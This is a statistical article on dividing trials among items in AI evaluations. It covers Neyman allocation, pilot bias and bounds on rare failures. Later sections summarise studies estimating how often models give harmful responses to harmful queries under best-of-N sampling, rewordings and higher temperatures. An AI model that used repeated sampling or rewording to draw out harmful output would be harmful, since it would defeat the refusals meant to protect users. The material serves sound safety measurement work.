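The optimal number of trials for an item is proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its cost per trial. An item with four times the variance gets twice as many trials, and an item that costs four times as much per trial gets half as many. With equal costs, this is Neyman allocation. The smallest possible variance of the mean score over $N$ items is $\big(\sum_j\sqrt{v_jc_j}\big)^2/(N^2B)$, where $v_j$ is the variance of a single trial on item $j$, $c_j$ is its cost and $B$ is the total budget.

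To get whole numbers of trials, the evaluator can give every item one trial and then keep adding a trial to the item with the largest $v_i/(c_i\,n_i(n_i+1))$, which is the fall in the sum per unit of cost. The value of $c_i$ should be the average cost of a trial, including failed trials. A failing agent may run until it uses up its token budget, so an evaluator who abandons long runs when money is short will discard failures more often than passes.

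The same rule covers settings. If the target is a weighted sum of scores, with weight $w_i$ on each pair of an item and a setting, the trials should be proportional to $|w_i|\sqrt{v_i/c_i}$. To compare two token budgets on the same items, an evaluator gives each item's two scores weights of equal size and opposite sign. If the variances are equal and a trial at the larger budget costs four times as much, the smaller budget should get twice as many trials. For the same total cost, this lowers the variance of the difference by only 10% compared with equal numbers of trials. If a trial at the larger budget costs ten times as much, the best split lowers it by 21%.

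*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies the similar question of how to divide a fixed number of judge queries among responses whose scoring noise differs. For a single item, suppose each run costs $a$ and has variance $v_a$, and each grading costs $g$ and adds variance $v_g$. The best number of gradings per transcript is then $\sqrt{v_g\,a/(v_a\,g)}$. If a grading costs a hundredth as much as a run and adds a quarter as much variance, the best number is five.

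### A suite of 100 items

Suppose a hypothetical suite has a budget of 1,900. Seventy items have a failure rate of 0.02 and a cost of 1 per trial, twenty have a rate of 0.3 and a cost of 1, and ten have a rate of 0.5 and a cost of 10. Running every item ten times uses the whole budget. The table compares this allocation with three others.

| Trials per item | 70 items, rate 0.02 | 20 items, rate 0.3 | 10 items, rate 0.5, cost 10 | Standard error of the suite score (points) |
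|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{v}$ | 3.9 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 0.93 |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$ | 15.6 | 15.6 | 4.9 | 0.93 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{v/c}$ | 7.6 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 0.80 |

The optimum is about 8, 25 and 9 trials. These rounded numbers slightly exceed the budget, but 8, 27 and 8 trials cost exactly 1,900 and also give 0.80. The variance is 21% lower than with ten trials each, so matching the precision of equal allocation would cost about 1,500 instead of 1,900.

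Allocating trials by standard deviation alone, or by cost alone, gives a larger standard error than running every item ten times. The first method spends too much on the ten expensive items, and the second runs too few trials on them.

The gain also depends on good estimates of the standard deviations. If each estimate is too high or too low by a factor $x$, with equal chance, the variance of the suite score rises by a factor of about $\big((x+1/x)/2\big)^2$. This is an increase of 5% for $x = 1.25$, 17% for $x = 1.5$ and 56% for $x = 2$. In the example, errors larger than a factor of about 1.6 make the supposedly optimal split worse than ten trials each.

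The figures above are for the fixed-suite mean. If the 100 items are a random sample of tasks and the target is the population mean, differences between items add a variance of 0.0279/100. The standard error is then 1.90 points with ten trials each and 1.85 with the best split. Nearly all the gain disappears, because extra trials can't reduce the 1.67 points that come from the sampling of tasks. If more tasks of the same kind were available for free, the evaluator could run 1,000 of them once each for the same 1,900 and get a standard error of 1.04 points.

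### Average variance, variance of the average and the worst item

Minimising IMSPE over a list of items means minimising the average of their variances, but a suite score needs the variance of the average. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the items' true scores, given the trials so far. The two targets are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_{ii} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}.$$

With unrelated items, every covariance between different items is zero. The second target is then the first divided by $N$, and both lead to the same split. Once a surrogate links the items, they can lead to opposite choices. One more trial of item $j$, with noise variance $r_j$, lowers the sum of the variances by the first quantity below and the variance of the summed score by the second:

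$$\frac{\sum_i C_{ij}^2}{C_{jj}+r_j}, \qquad \frac{\big(\sum_i C_{ij}\big)^2}{C_{jj}+r_j}.$$

Suppose ten items each have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.3, an eleventh unrelated item has variance 2, and every trial has noise variance 1. The first formula gives 1.33 for a trial of the eleventh item and 0.91 for a trial of a correlated item, so the eleventh is the better choice under IMSPE. The second formula gives 1.33 and 6.85, which makes a trial of a correlated item about five times as useful. Errors on correlated items tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel in the average, and one trial helps correct all ten. An evaluator who builds batches with the greedy search for IMSPE can keep that search for a suite score, but should use the second formula divided by the cost of the trial.

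Another common target is the accuracy of the worst-estimated item. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study it as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses which random source to sample. The best split makes $v_i/n_i$ equal for all items, so trials are proportional to the variance instead of its square root. In the 100-item suite, this means about 1, 13 and 16 trials. Every item's failure rate then has a standard error of 12.7 points, compared with 15.8 for the worst items under equal allocation. But the standard error of the suite score rises to 1.27 points, the largest of any split considered here, so a bandit algorithm that is optimal for this target can be a poor choice for a leaderboard.

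### What a short pilot gets wrong

The evaluator doesn't know the variances in advance, but she can estimate them by first running each item a few times. For AI evaluations, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose querying the model a fixed number of times on every question, calculating each question's sample standard deviation, and allocating the remaining queries in proportion to it. They don't specify how many initial queries to use, include costs, or test the procedure.

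Their repeats are also rewordings of a question instead of identical trials. In their experiments with seven small open models, the score on a benchmark's original wording differed from the average over 20 rewordings by up to 15 points. Trials that each use a new wording therefore estimate a different pass rate from trials that repeat one wording, and the evaluator has to choose which rate to estimate before allocating trials.

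With pass/fail results, three trials can give only two values for the sample variance. It is 0 if the results agree and 1/3 if they don't. An item with a failure rate of 0.3 gives three identical results with probability

$$0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37,$$

and then looks noiseless. In the 100-item suite, about 76 items would look noiseless on average, including 7 of the 20 with a rate of 0.3 and 2 or 3 of the 10 with a rate of 0.5. Four or so of the 70 quiet items would have mixed results, and the pilot would rate them exactly as noisy as the coin-flip items.

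In the two-step procedure, an item with an estimated standard deviation of zero gets no further trials. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the same failure in experiments that compare two treatments. If one group's pilot results are all identical, the main round assigns nobody to that group, and the experimenter can't estimate its average from that round. Having one pilot result that differs from the rest helps little, because the estimated standard deviation can still be far too small.

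Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split, however large the main round. This happens when the groups are about equally noisy, so there is little to gain, and when the results have heavy tails. Rare failures are an extreme case of heavy tails, with an excess kurtosis of 45 at a failure rate of 0.02. Cai and Rafi studied treatment experiments, but their warning applies to seventy of the items in the example.

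A pilot can also bias the final score. Suppose the evaluator runs seven more trials only when the first three are mixed, and then pools everything she has. For the item with a rate of 0.3, there are four cases:

| Failures in the pilot | Probability | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 1 |

The pooled estimate averages 0.24 instead of 0.30. If a pilot has no failures, its estimate stays at zero permanently, while further trials pull the estimates from unluckier mixed pilots back towards 0.3. For a failure rate $p$, the bias is $-0.7\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$ and reaches -6.7 percentage points at $p = 0.21$.

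Such biases don't average out over a suite in which most failure rates are below one half. The true average failure rate in the example is 12.4%, but this procedure would give 10.3% on average. That 2.1-point error is more than twice the standard error from running everything ten times. The two-step procedure with a three-trial pilot concentrates even more trials on the mixed items, and if the evaluator pools the results, the bias grows to about 2.7 points.

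Carpentier and colleagues found a related problem in algorithms that update the allocation after every sample. In their simulations with two sources, the excess error over the ideal split stayed flat as the variances became more unequal if both sources were normal, but grew if one was two-valued. The likely cause is that the sample mean and sample variance are linked in two-valued results. For a source that returns +1 or −1 with equal probability, the sample variance is highest when the sample mean is closest to the truth, so the algorithm keeps sampling the source when its estimate is already good and moves on when the estimate is bad.

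### Protecting the allocation and the score

A *prior on each rate* stops an item from looking noiseless after three trials. The evaluator can estimate a Beta prior from the whole pilot and replace each item's sample variance with the expected value of $p(1-p)$ given that item's results. In the example, a prior for the failure rate with the right mean and spread is roughly Beta(0.36, 2.53). An item with no failures in three trials then has an expected variance of 0.049, and an item with one failure has 0.152. The first item gets 57% as many further trials as the second, instead of none.

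The prior also reduces bias in the final score. If the evaluator keeps the rule of running seven more trials after a mixed pilot but averages the items' posterior means, the reported failure rate is 12.8% on average, which is 0.4 points too high instead of 2.1 points too low. The remaining error arises because the real mixture of items doesn't follow a Beta distribution.

A *minimum number of trials* per item is a safeguard that requires few extra trials. In the example, the optimal allocation already gives even the quietest items about eight trials, so a minimum of five would not change it. Raising the total from three trials to five for clean items and from ten to twelve for mixed ones halves the bias from pooling. Some bandit algorithms set the minimum at the square root of the total number of samples, but this only makes sense for a few sources. With 100 items and 1,000 trials, it would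 require 32 trials of each item, or 3,200 in all.

Carpentier and colleagues use a more flexible way to guard against underestimating a variance. They allocate samples by an upper confidence bound on each source's variance, so a source with few samples gets more than its estimated variance alone would justify. As results come in, the bound shrinks and the source stops getting extra samples.

*Fresh trials for the final estimate* remove the bias completely. The evaluator uses the pilot only to decide how many new trials each item gets, and calculates the score from the new trials alone. The pilot can take up a large share of the available trials. In the example, three pilot trials of every item use 570 of the 1,900 trials and leave 1,330. Even if the pilot gave every variance exactly, the standard error would be 0.95, which is worse than the 0.90 from running ten trials of every item without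 a pilot.

The evaluator can keep the pilot results without bringing back the bias if she combines the two rounds with the same fixed weights for every item, such as one quarter for the pilot average and three quarters for the new average. Each average is unbiased, and the weights don't depend on the pilot results. Every item needs at least one new trial. With ideal allocation of the new trials, the standard error is 0.82, which preserves most of the gain. Alternatively, she can skip the pilot and take the variances from trials of an earlier version of the model, if the same items are still noisy.

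Random selection with known probabilities is another way to avoid bias. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) predict each item's result from earlier models' results and choose the next item at random, with probabilities that can change after every answer. They correct the average prediction using the gap between each chosen item's actual and predicted result, divided by the probability of choosing that item. The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. For an idealised version where each item's pass rate $p$ is known, they prove that the best probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation used in Neyman allocation. On two benchmark suites, the method matched the interval width of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries.

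Wu and colleagues choose which items to run, not how often to repeat them. Their weighting would also work for repeated trials, since the expected result of each new trial is the item's pass rate. But choosing items at random adds variance whenever the predictions are wrong, so the method is most attractive when the budget is too small to run every item.

Finally, the evaluator should spread the trials over several batches and randomize the order within each. Adaptive allocation gives noisy items most of their trials late, so a change in the served model affects their results more than those of less noisy items. If every failure rate rises by 2 points after the pilot, the pooled rate rises by 1.8 points for an item with 3 pilot trials and 22 later ones, but by 1.25 points for an item with 3 pilot trials and 5 later ones. If the pilot rate instead gets a fixed weight of one quarter and the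 later rate three quarters, both items rise by 1.5 points. Shuffling items, settings and models within each batch keeps shorter disturbances, such as an hour of server trouble, from affecting only one kind of item or only one of two models being compared.

### How much adaptive allocation has saved

The most direct evidence on repeated trials comes from *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), which uses a two-stage Neyman rule to estimate a benchmark's average score. It estimates the variances with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which items share information much as they do under a fitted prior. Across 107 pairings of a benchmark with a model checkpoint, and budgets of 8 to 64 trials per task, the rule lowered the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with uniform allocation. It also did better than rules that used the sample variances or a separate prior for each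 task. The 21% reduction in the 100-item example falls within that range. The published reductions lower the standard error by 7% to 19%, which is useful but not enough to make up for an evaluation that is far too small. The budgets were measured in trials, not money, and there appears to be no published test of the cost-weighted rule on repeated trials of an AI suite.

Kher and colleagues report larger savings, but they estimate a different quantity: the number of prompts with a pass rate above a threshold, such as 0.9. After each result, their greedy rule picks the prompt whose next trial should most reduce the variance of that estimate. On household tasks and web-search questions, it needed 43 to 44% fewer trials than cycling through the prompts in order. On a set of harmful requests, it saved no trials when the threshold for the refusal rate was 0.95, because nearly all the prompts behaved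 alike, but it saved 54 to 84% at thresholds of 0.8 and below.

Those savings measure how quickly each rule approaches the Bayesian model's answer after all the recorded trials, which numbered 20 per prompt for the two agent tasks. After an average of ten trials per prompt, the error from cycling was 3.0 and 3.4 times the error of the greedy rule. When Kher and colleagues instead compared both rules with a plain count from the recorded pass rates, the ratios dropped to 1.02 and 1.11. The plain count from 20 trials is noisy, which hides some of the advantage, but the large savings depend on accepting the model's answer as the truth. The choice of prior also matters. On the harmful requests, after five trials per prompt, the average error in the count differed by 60 to 70 prompts out of 100 between the best and worst of five priors.

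For comparisons between two systems, Kher and colleagues recommend giving both the same number of trials on each prompt, so that none of the measured difference comes from the allocation. This is a sensible precaution for estimates that rely on a prior, because the prior has more influence where there are fewer trials. It isn't needed for unbiased item averages, and it can make the better system harder to identify. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 trials per system, matched allocation picked the better system in 84.1% of runs, compared with 91.8% for separate allocation and 73.5% for cycling.

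Other studies reduce the number of items instead of repeats. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of answers that experts label. The researchers have a smaller model answer every question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers vary. Groups with more variation get more labels. Across four benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with 15 to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). Each chosen question gets one answer from the model under test and one label, so the result is not direct evidence about repeated trials.

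On a set of corrected exam questions, Liu and colleagues' method did almost as well with the smaller model's estimates of the standard deviation within each group as with the true values. Its squared error was 83.7% of that of uniform sampling with the estimates and 82.8% with the true values, compared with 91.4% when the questions were grouped without adjusting for noise. The method also adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 for pass/fail results, so no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to get a label as any other, apart from rounding. A heavily flattened version of Neyman allocation was thus almost as good as the ideal one, which is encouraging for an evaluator who has only rough variance estimates for allocating repeats.

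*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) takes costs into account when choosing items to rank several models. At the same cost, its adaptive choices usually ranked the models more accurately than random ones. The advantage shrank as budgets grew, and random choice did as well or slightly better on two datasets at a budget of 20 items per model.

*A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026) proves a limit on how accurate any adaptive rule can be for the worst-estimated group. The excess error over an allocation that knows the variances shrinks no faster than the square root of the ratio of groups to samples, so halving it takes four times as many trials per item. The bound has an unspecified constant, so it can't predict the excess error at ten trials per item. It does show that the difficulty depends on the kind of result,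 and that relative differences in variance are harder to learn for pass/fail items with low variance. For example, estimating a failure rate of 0.02 with a standard error of half its value takes about 200 trials.

### Replaying recorded trials

The published savings range from nothing to more than half, so an evaluator can't assume that a rule will help on her own suite. She can find out by recording many trials of every item once and replaying different rules on the record:

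1. Run every item many times under the settings of interest, and store each trial's result, cost and time.
2. Treat the recorded results of an item as its true distribution. The average over items of the recorded means is then the correct suite score.
3. Let a rule choose trials until it has spent the budget, pilot included. Each time it asks for a trial of an item, draw one of that item's recorded results at random and put it back.
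4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and do the same for uniform allocation with the same budget.
5. Compare the rules' average error, which shows bias, and their mean squared error, which includes both bias and noise.

When allocation rules are tested on stored results, it matters whether each result is put back after it is drawn. If an item has 20 recorded trials and a rule draws 15 of them without replacement, the error against the record has only about a quarter of the variance that 15 new trials would give. All rules then look more accurate than they are, and their results become identical once they have used up the record. Kher and colleagues replayed their rules 1,000 times on stored results and reached this limit at 20 trials per prompt on the agent tasks. The adaptive rules kept choosing two of the harmful requests, so they had to record 200 more trials for these beyond the original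 100.

The record also has to be long enough to contain rare failures. An item with a failure rate of 0.02 has no failures in 20 trials with probability 0.67, and the replay would then treat it as noiseless. This makes rules that stop running such items too early look better than they are. In the 100-item suite, about 47 of the 70 quiet items would have no recorded failures after 20 trials, but only about 9 after 100.

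A few thousand replays are enough to detect a useful gain. The ratio of two mean squared errors has a relative standard error of about 6% with 1,000 replays and about 4% with 3,000, the number Liu and colleagues used for their label-saving method. The replays need almost no compute, but recording a hundred trials of every item in the example would take 19,000 trials, ten times the budget of one evaluation. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the evaluator will use the suite many times or can record a cheaper model whose results are noisy on the same items. She should also replay the rule on a second model, with any variance estimates or priors taken from the first, because a new version may always solve the items that were noisy for an old one.

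## When the variance or a rare failure is the target

Estimating how erratic an agent is, or how often it does something dangerous, calls for a different split of trials than estimating its average score. For rare failures, the best split can be nearly the reverse of the best split for an average score.

### Which variance

The *within-item variance* $v_i$ measures how much single trials of an item differ, and running more trials doesn't change it. The *variance of the suite score* over repeated evaluations is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i v_i/n_i$, which shrinks as the trial counts $n_i$ grow. An estimated variance, like an estimated mean, also has its own uncertainty.

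Suppose 500 items have roughly normal graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 between trials, and an evaluator runs each item twice. The suite score then has a standard error of 0.006. She can estimate that standard error accurately, because the average of the 500 sample variances has a relative standard error of 6%. But the variance estimate for any single item has a relative standard error of 141%, so she can't tell which items are erratic.

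To find out, she needs more trials, and the best way to divide them depends on which errors matter. For normal scores, the sample variance from $n_i$ trials has variance $2v_i^2/(n_i-1)$. If she wants to minimise the total squared error of the variances, she should equalise the benefit of one more trial across items, which gives

$$n_i - 1 \;\propto\; v_i.$$

The same split gives the most accurate error bar for a suite score with equal trials per item, because the errors of independent variance estimates add up in the same way. If she cares about relative errors instead, she should work with the log variances. The error variance of $\log \hat v_i$ is about $2/(n_i-1)$, which does not involve $v_i$, so the best design gives every item the same number of trials. (If items differ in cost, she should divide by $\sqrt{c_i}$ in both cases.)

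The table applies three rules to two items with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05 and a total of 102 trials.

| Target | Trials (noisy item, quiet item) | Relative error of the noisy item's variance | Relative error of the quiet item's variance | Total squared error of the two means (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 82, 20 | 16% | 32% | 1.00 |
| Variances | 95, 7 | 15% | 58% | 1.27 |
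| Log variances | 51, 51 | 20% | 20% | 1.36 |

Equal replication is also the only one of these designs that needs no pilot.

This may help explain why randomly scattered repeats gave the best noise estimates in the simulator experiment with 1,000 random functions. hetGP models the log variance, and a replicate is equally informative about a log variance wherever it falls, whereas Binois and colleagues chose their sequential runs to improve the estimate of the mean. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, not their finding. The scattered design also covered the input range evenly, which might explain the result by itself.

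None of this applies directly to pass/fail items, whose variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The standard error of the estimated variance is about $|1-2p|\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is largest at pass rates of about 15% and 85% and nearly vanishes at 50%, where even a poor estimate of $p$ gives almost the right variance. For example, estimates of 40% and 60% both give a variance of 0.24, while the variance at 50% is 0.25.

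### What zero failures can show

If an item has failure rate $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound after a clean record:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand argued for it in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces its later use in medicine and reliability engineering, where it is common to observe no failures.

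Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table gives the chance of seeing no failures at three failure rates, with a column for ten trials added to Kaur's figures. The size 520 matches AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, and 2,100 matches the largest suite Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 10 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
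|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 59% | 12% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| *Upper bound if no trial fails* | 26% | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

An evaluator needs 299 trials to keep the chance of a record with no failures below 5% if the failure rate is 1 in 100, and about 3,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. Kaur doesn't conclude that safety benchmarks are useless. With 520 trials, a record with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

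The bound depends on what counts as a trial. A thousand trials without a failure, spread evenly over 100 items, put the average failure rate of those items below 0.3%, but any one of them has had only ten trials and could still fail 26% of the time. Kaur also discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw at least one such response in five. It gives no rate per response, which is what users experience. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' safety reports variously count repeated attempts at one task, tasks with 30 attempts each, and tasks with 5 to 30 attempts each. It adds that a 0% reported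 without a denominator may be rounded, so it may not mean zero failures.

### Why variance-driven rules neglect rare failures

Under Neyman allocation, an item that fails once in 1,000 trials gets about a sixteenth as many trials as an item that fails half the time. This allocation suits the average score, which the rare failure hardly affects, but it is wrong if the rare failure is a deleted database and the common one is a badly formatted table.

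If the evaluator instead minimises the squared relative errors of the failure rates, the best number of trials for each item is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$. The rarely failing item should then get about 32 times as many trials as the item that fails half the time.

The neglect is worse in practice, because a rule that relies on sample variances never returns to an item whose pilot runs showed no failures. A confidence bound on the failure rate helps only if it stays wide enough when the sample variance is zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with safety limits, proves that a valid bound based on the sample variance must have a positive width in that case, because a source with an unsafe average can produce the same constant sample as a safe one.

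### An isolated failure under a smooth surface

A surrogate that shares information between items can make a rare failure harder to detect. Suppose failure rates across a suite are mostly near zero, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and one item fails once in ten trials. The kernel gives that item a correlation of 0.95 with a neighbour that the evaluator has tested enough to know that it never fails. The neighbour's result cuts the item's prior variance from 0.01 to about 0.001, while the noise variance of the item's ten-trial average is about 0.009. The surrogate therefore gives the item's own results a weight of about a tenth and predicts a failure rate of 1% instead of the observed 10%.

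The prediction also has a small variance, so a design that minimises IMSPE is unlikely to test the item again. A second Gaussian process for the noise doesn't help. It also assumes smoothness, so clean neighbours pull down the item's noise estimate too.

Shrinking the estimate is correct if similar items fail at similar rates, but there is evidence that they don't when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries, with no attempt to trick the target model, and estimated the failure rate for each version. The rewordings often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of the 25. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the contrast, and estimates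 near one in a million are very uncertain. Still, the two versions ask for the same thing, so a kernel based on embeddings, which reflect meaning, would probably give them a high correlation despite the gap in their estimated failure rates.

Llewellyn and colleagues found that near-copies of a prompt behave alike. The two results may be compatible, because the prompts in that study succeeded often enough for 25 trials to measure the rate. A kernel that works at rates of 10% or 30% could still fail when the rate is one in 10,000.

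### Targets that replace IMSPE

IMSPE adds up squared errors in the mean, so errors at very low failure rates contribute almost nothing to it. An evaluator who is worried about rare failures has better targets.

An evaluator who wants an upper bound of $u$ on every item's failure rate should start with about $3/u$ trials per item. If an item has no failures in $n$ trials, the bound is about $3/n$, and one failure raises it to about $4.7/n$. Extra trials should therefore go to the items with failures, unless their failure rate is clearly too high.

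When the goal is *locating a threshold*, such as a failure rate of 1%, the items near the threshold need the most trials. Separating an item's rate from 1% by two standard errors takes about 120 trials if the rate is 5%, about 780 if it is 2%, and only a handful if it is 50%. Neyman allocation would send the most trials to the 50% item, even though it needs the fewest. The same reasoning applies when searching over a setting, for instance to find the temperature at which a failure rate first exceeds 1%.

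The third target is *the chance of at least one failure in $N$ attempts*, averaged over items. It matters when users or attackers can try again. As with the model that solved 172 of 500 tasks, the average rate alone doesn't determine this chance, which also depends on how much the rate varies across items.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts and two Llama 2 models. They took 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 decoding settings. The share of individual responses that were harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature, because more prompts went from a practically zero rate of harmful responses to a slightly higher rate.

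They also give a formula for judge error. If the true failure rate is $p$ and a judge catches a share $t$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $w$ of safe responses, the measured rate is $tp + w(1-p)$. With $p = 0.001$, $t = 0.9$ and $w = 0.01$, this is 1.1%, or eleven times the true rate. With the same $w$ and independent judging errors, a model that never fails would appear to fail at least once in 100 attempts on 63% of items. An evaluator looking for rare failures therefore needs to check the flagged responses by hand or with a second judge.

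Under this third target, items with a failure rate near $1/(2N)$ should get the most trials. Items that fail much more often are almost certain to fail within $N$ attempts, and items that fail much less often almost certainly won't. For $N = 1{,}000$, this rate is about 1 in 2,000. She can't identify the items that have it with a pilot of practical size, so she has to model how failure rates vary across the suite.

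### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the items' failure rates follow a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution. The expected share of items with no failure in $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

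where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The clean share falls as a power of $N$, and $\alpha$ sets the speed. If a share $F_n$ of the items failed at least once in $n$ recorded attempts, the forecast for $N$ attempts is

$$F_N \approx 1 - (1-F_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of items failed within 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.4$, about 84% should fail within 1,000.

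Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 harmful queries from the benchmark HarmBench. They combined three automated attempt generators, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges, and recorded 10,000 attempts per query for each of the twelve combinations. From a random 100 attempts per query, they predicted the share of queries with at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6 at worst. Plugging each query's observed failure rate $\hat p$ into $1-(1-\hat p)^N$ gave an error of 12.04 points, because the formula gives a query with no failures in 100 attempts zero probability of ever failing.

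They also asked whether a fixed budget should go to many queries or to many trials per query. Some repetition is necessary, because with a single trial per query one can estimate the average rate but not its spread. In a calculation with 10,000 trials, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten trials on each of 1,000 queries. The differences were smaller in the real data. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the trials per query in brackets.

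| Total trials | 40 queries | 80 queries | 159 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 2.27 (200) | 2.19 (100) | 2.15 (50) |
| About 800 | 3.46 (20) | 2.98 (10) | 3.42 (5) |

Cutting the budget to a tenth added only about one point to the error, so the exact split matters little here. Errors rose somewhat when the researchers split trials unevenly, drawing each query's number of trials at random between one and twice the average. An evaluator who has allocated trials adaptively for a suite score may therefore get a worse forecast from the same data.

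The forecast relies on the shape of the Beta distribution close to zero. A hundred trials can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from zero, so the forecast of how many clean items will eventually fail depends on a curve fitted to the more fragile ones. A Beta distribution implies that every item will eventually fail. In the example above, the forecast for a million attempts is 99%, but if a fifth of the items can never fail, the true figure can't exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues give a version with a separate share of unbreakable items, but that share is hard to estimate for the same reason, since an item with no failures in 100 trials could be unbreakable or could just fail rarely.

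In the paper's own checks, the Beta distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. Where it failed, too many queries had rates near 0 or 1. The remaining forecast errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. The forecasting test covered only a tenfold extrapolation in cases where failure was common, with between 72% and 100% of queries failing within 1,000 attempts. It provides no direct evidence about a well-defended model that fails on a few items in a million attempts.

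### Making failures more frequent

Angell and colleagues show how much a small number of trials can miss. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries from each of five openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 1.6% of the queries when sampled once at temperature 0, and to 74% when sampled 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples per query, but the order reversed after about 1,000.

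Because such sampling requires so many responses, they use *importance sampling*. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and weight each failure by the ratio of that response's probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The weighted average estimates the original's failure rate without assuming anything about other queries. It matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights. The estimate can also be too low if the original model has a way of failing that the copy rarely reproduces, since a few hundred samples will usually miss it.

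They then used the distribution of estimated failure rates to forecast the worst rate among new queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split 7,725 rewordings at random into 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, so nearly every "new" query was a rewording of one already measured, which is an easier test than a new topic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of extreme resource use in twelve models, and its estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts.

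### Bounding the time to the first failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the tail. They define $T$ as the number of responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For a new prompt, they predict a lower bound $\hat L$ such that $T \ge \hat L$ with a chosen probability, say 90%.

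Many prompts produce no unsafe response before the budget runs out, so the evaluator learns only that $T$ is larger than the number of attempts. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from those trials. They train a model to predict how many attempts each prompt will take to produce an unsafe response. They then run a separate set of prompts to measure how often those predictions are too high, and adjust them until at most 10% are.

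They give each prompt either $f_i$ attempts or none, where $f_i$ is its predicted failure time, because a prompt is informative only if the evaluator runs it at least that long. If prompt $i$ is chosen with probability $\pi_i$, its result counts with weight $1/\pi_i$, and large weights make the estimate unstable. Minimising the average weight for a fixed expected number of attempts gives $\pi_i \propto 1/\sqrt{f_i}$, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a prompt with four times the predicted failure time is half as likely to be run.

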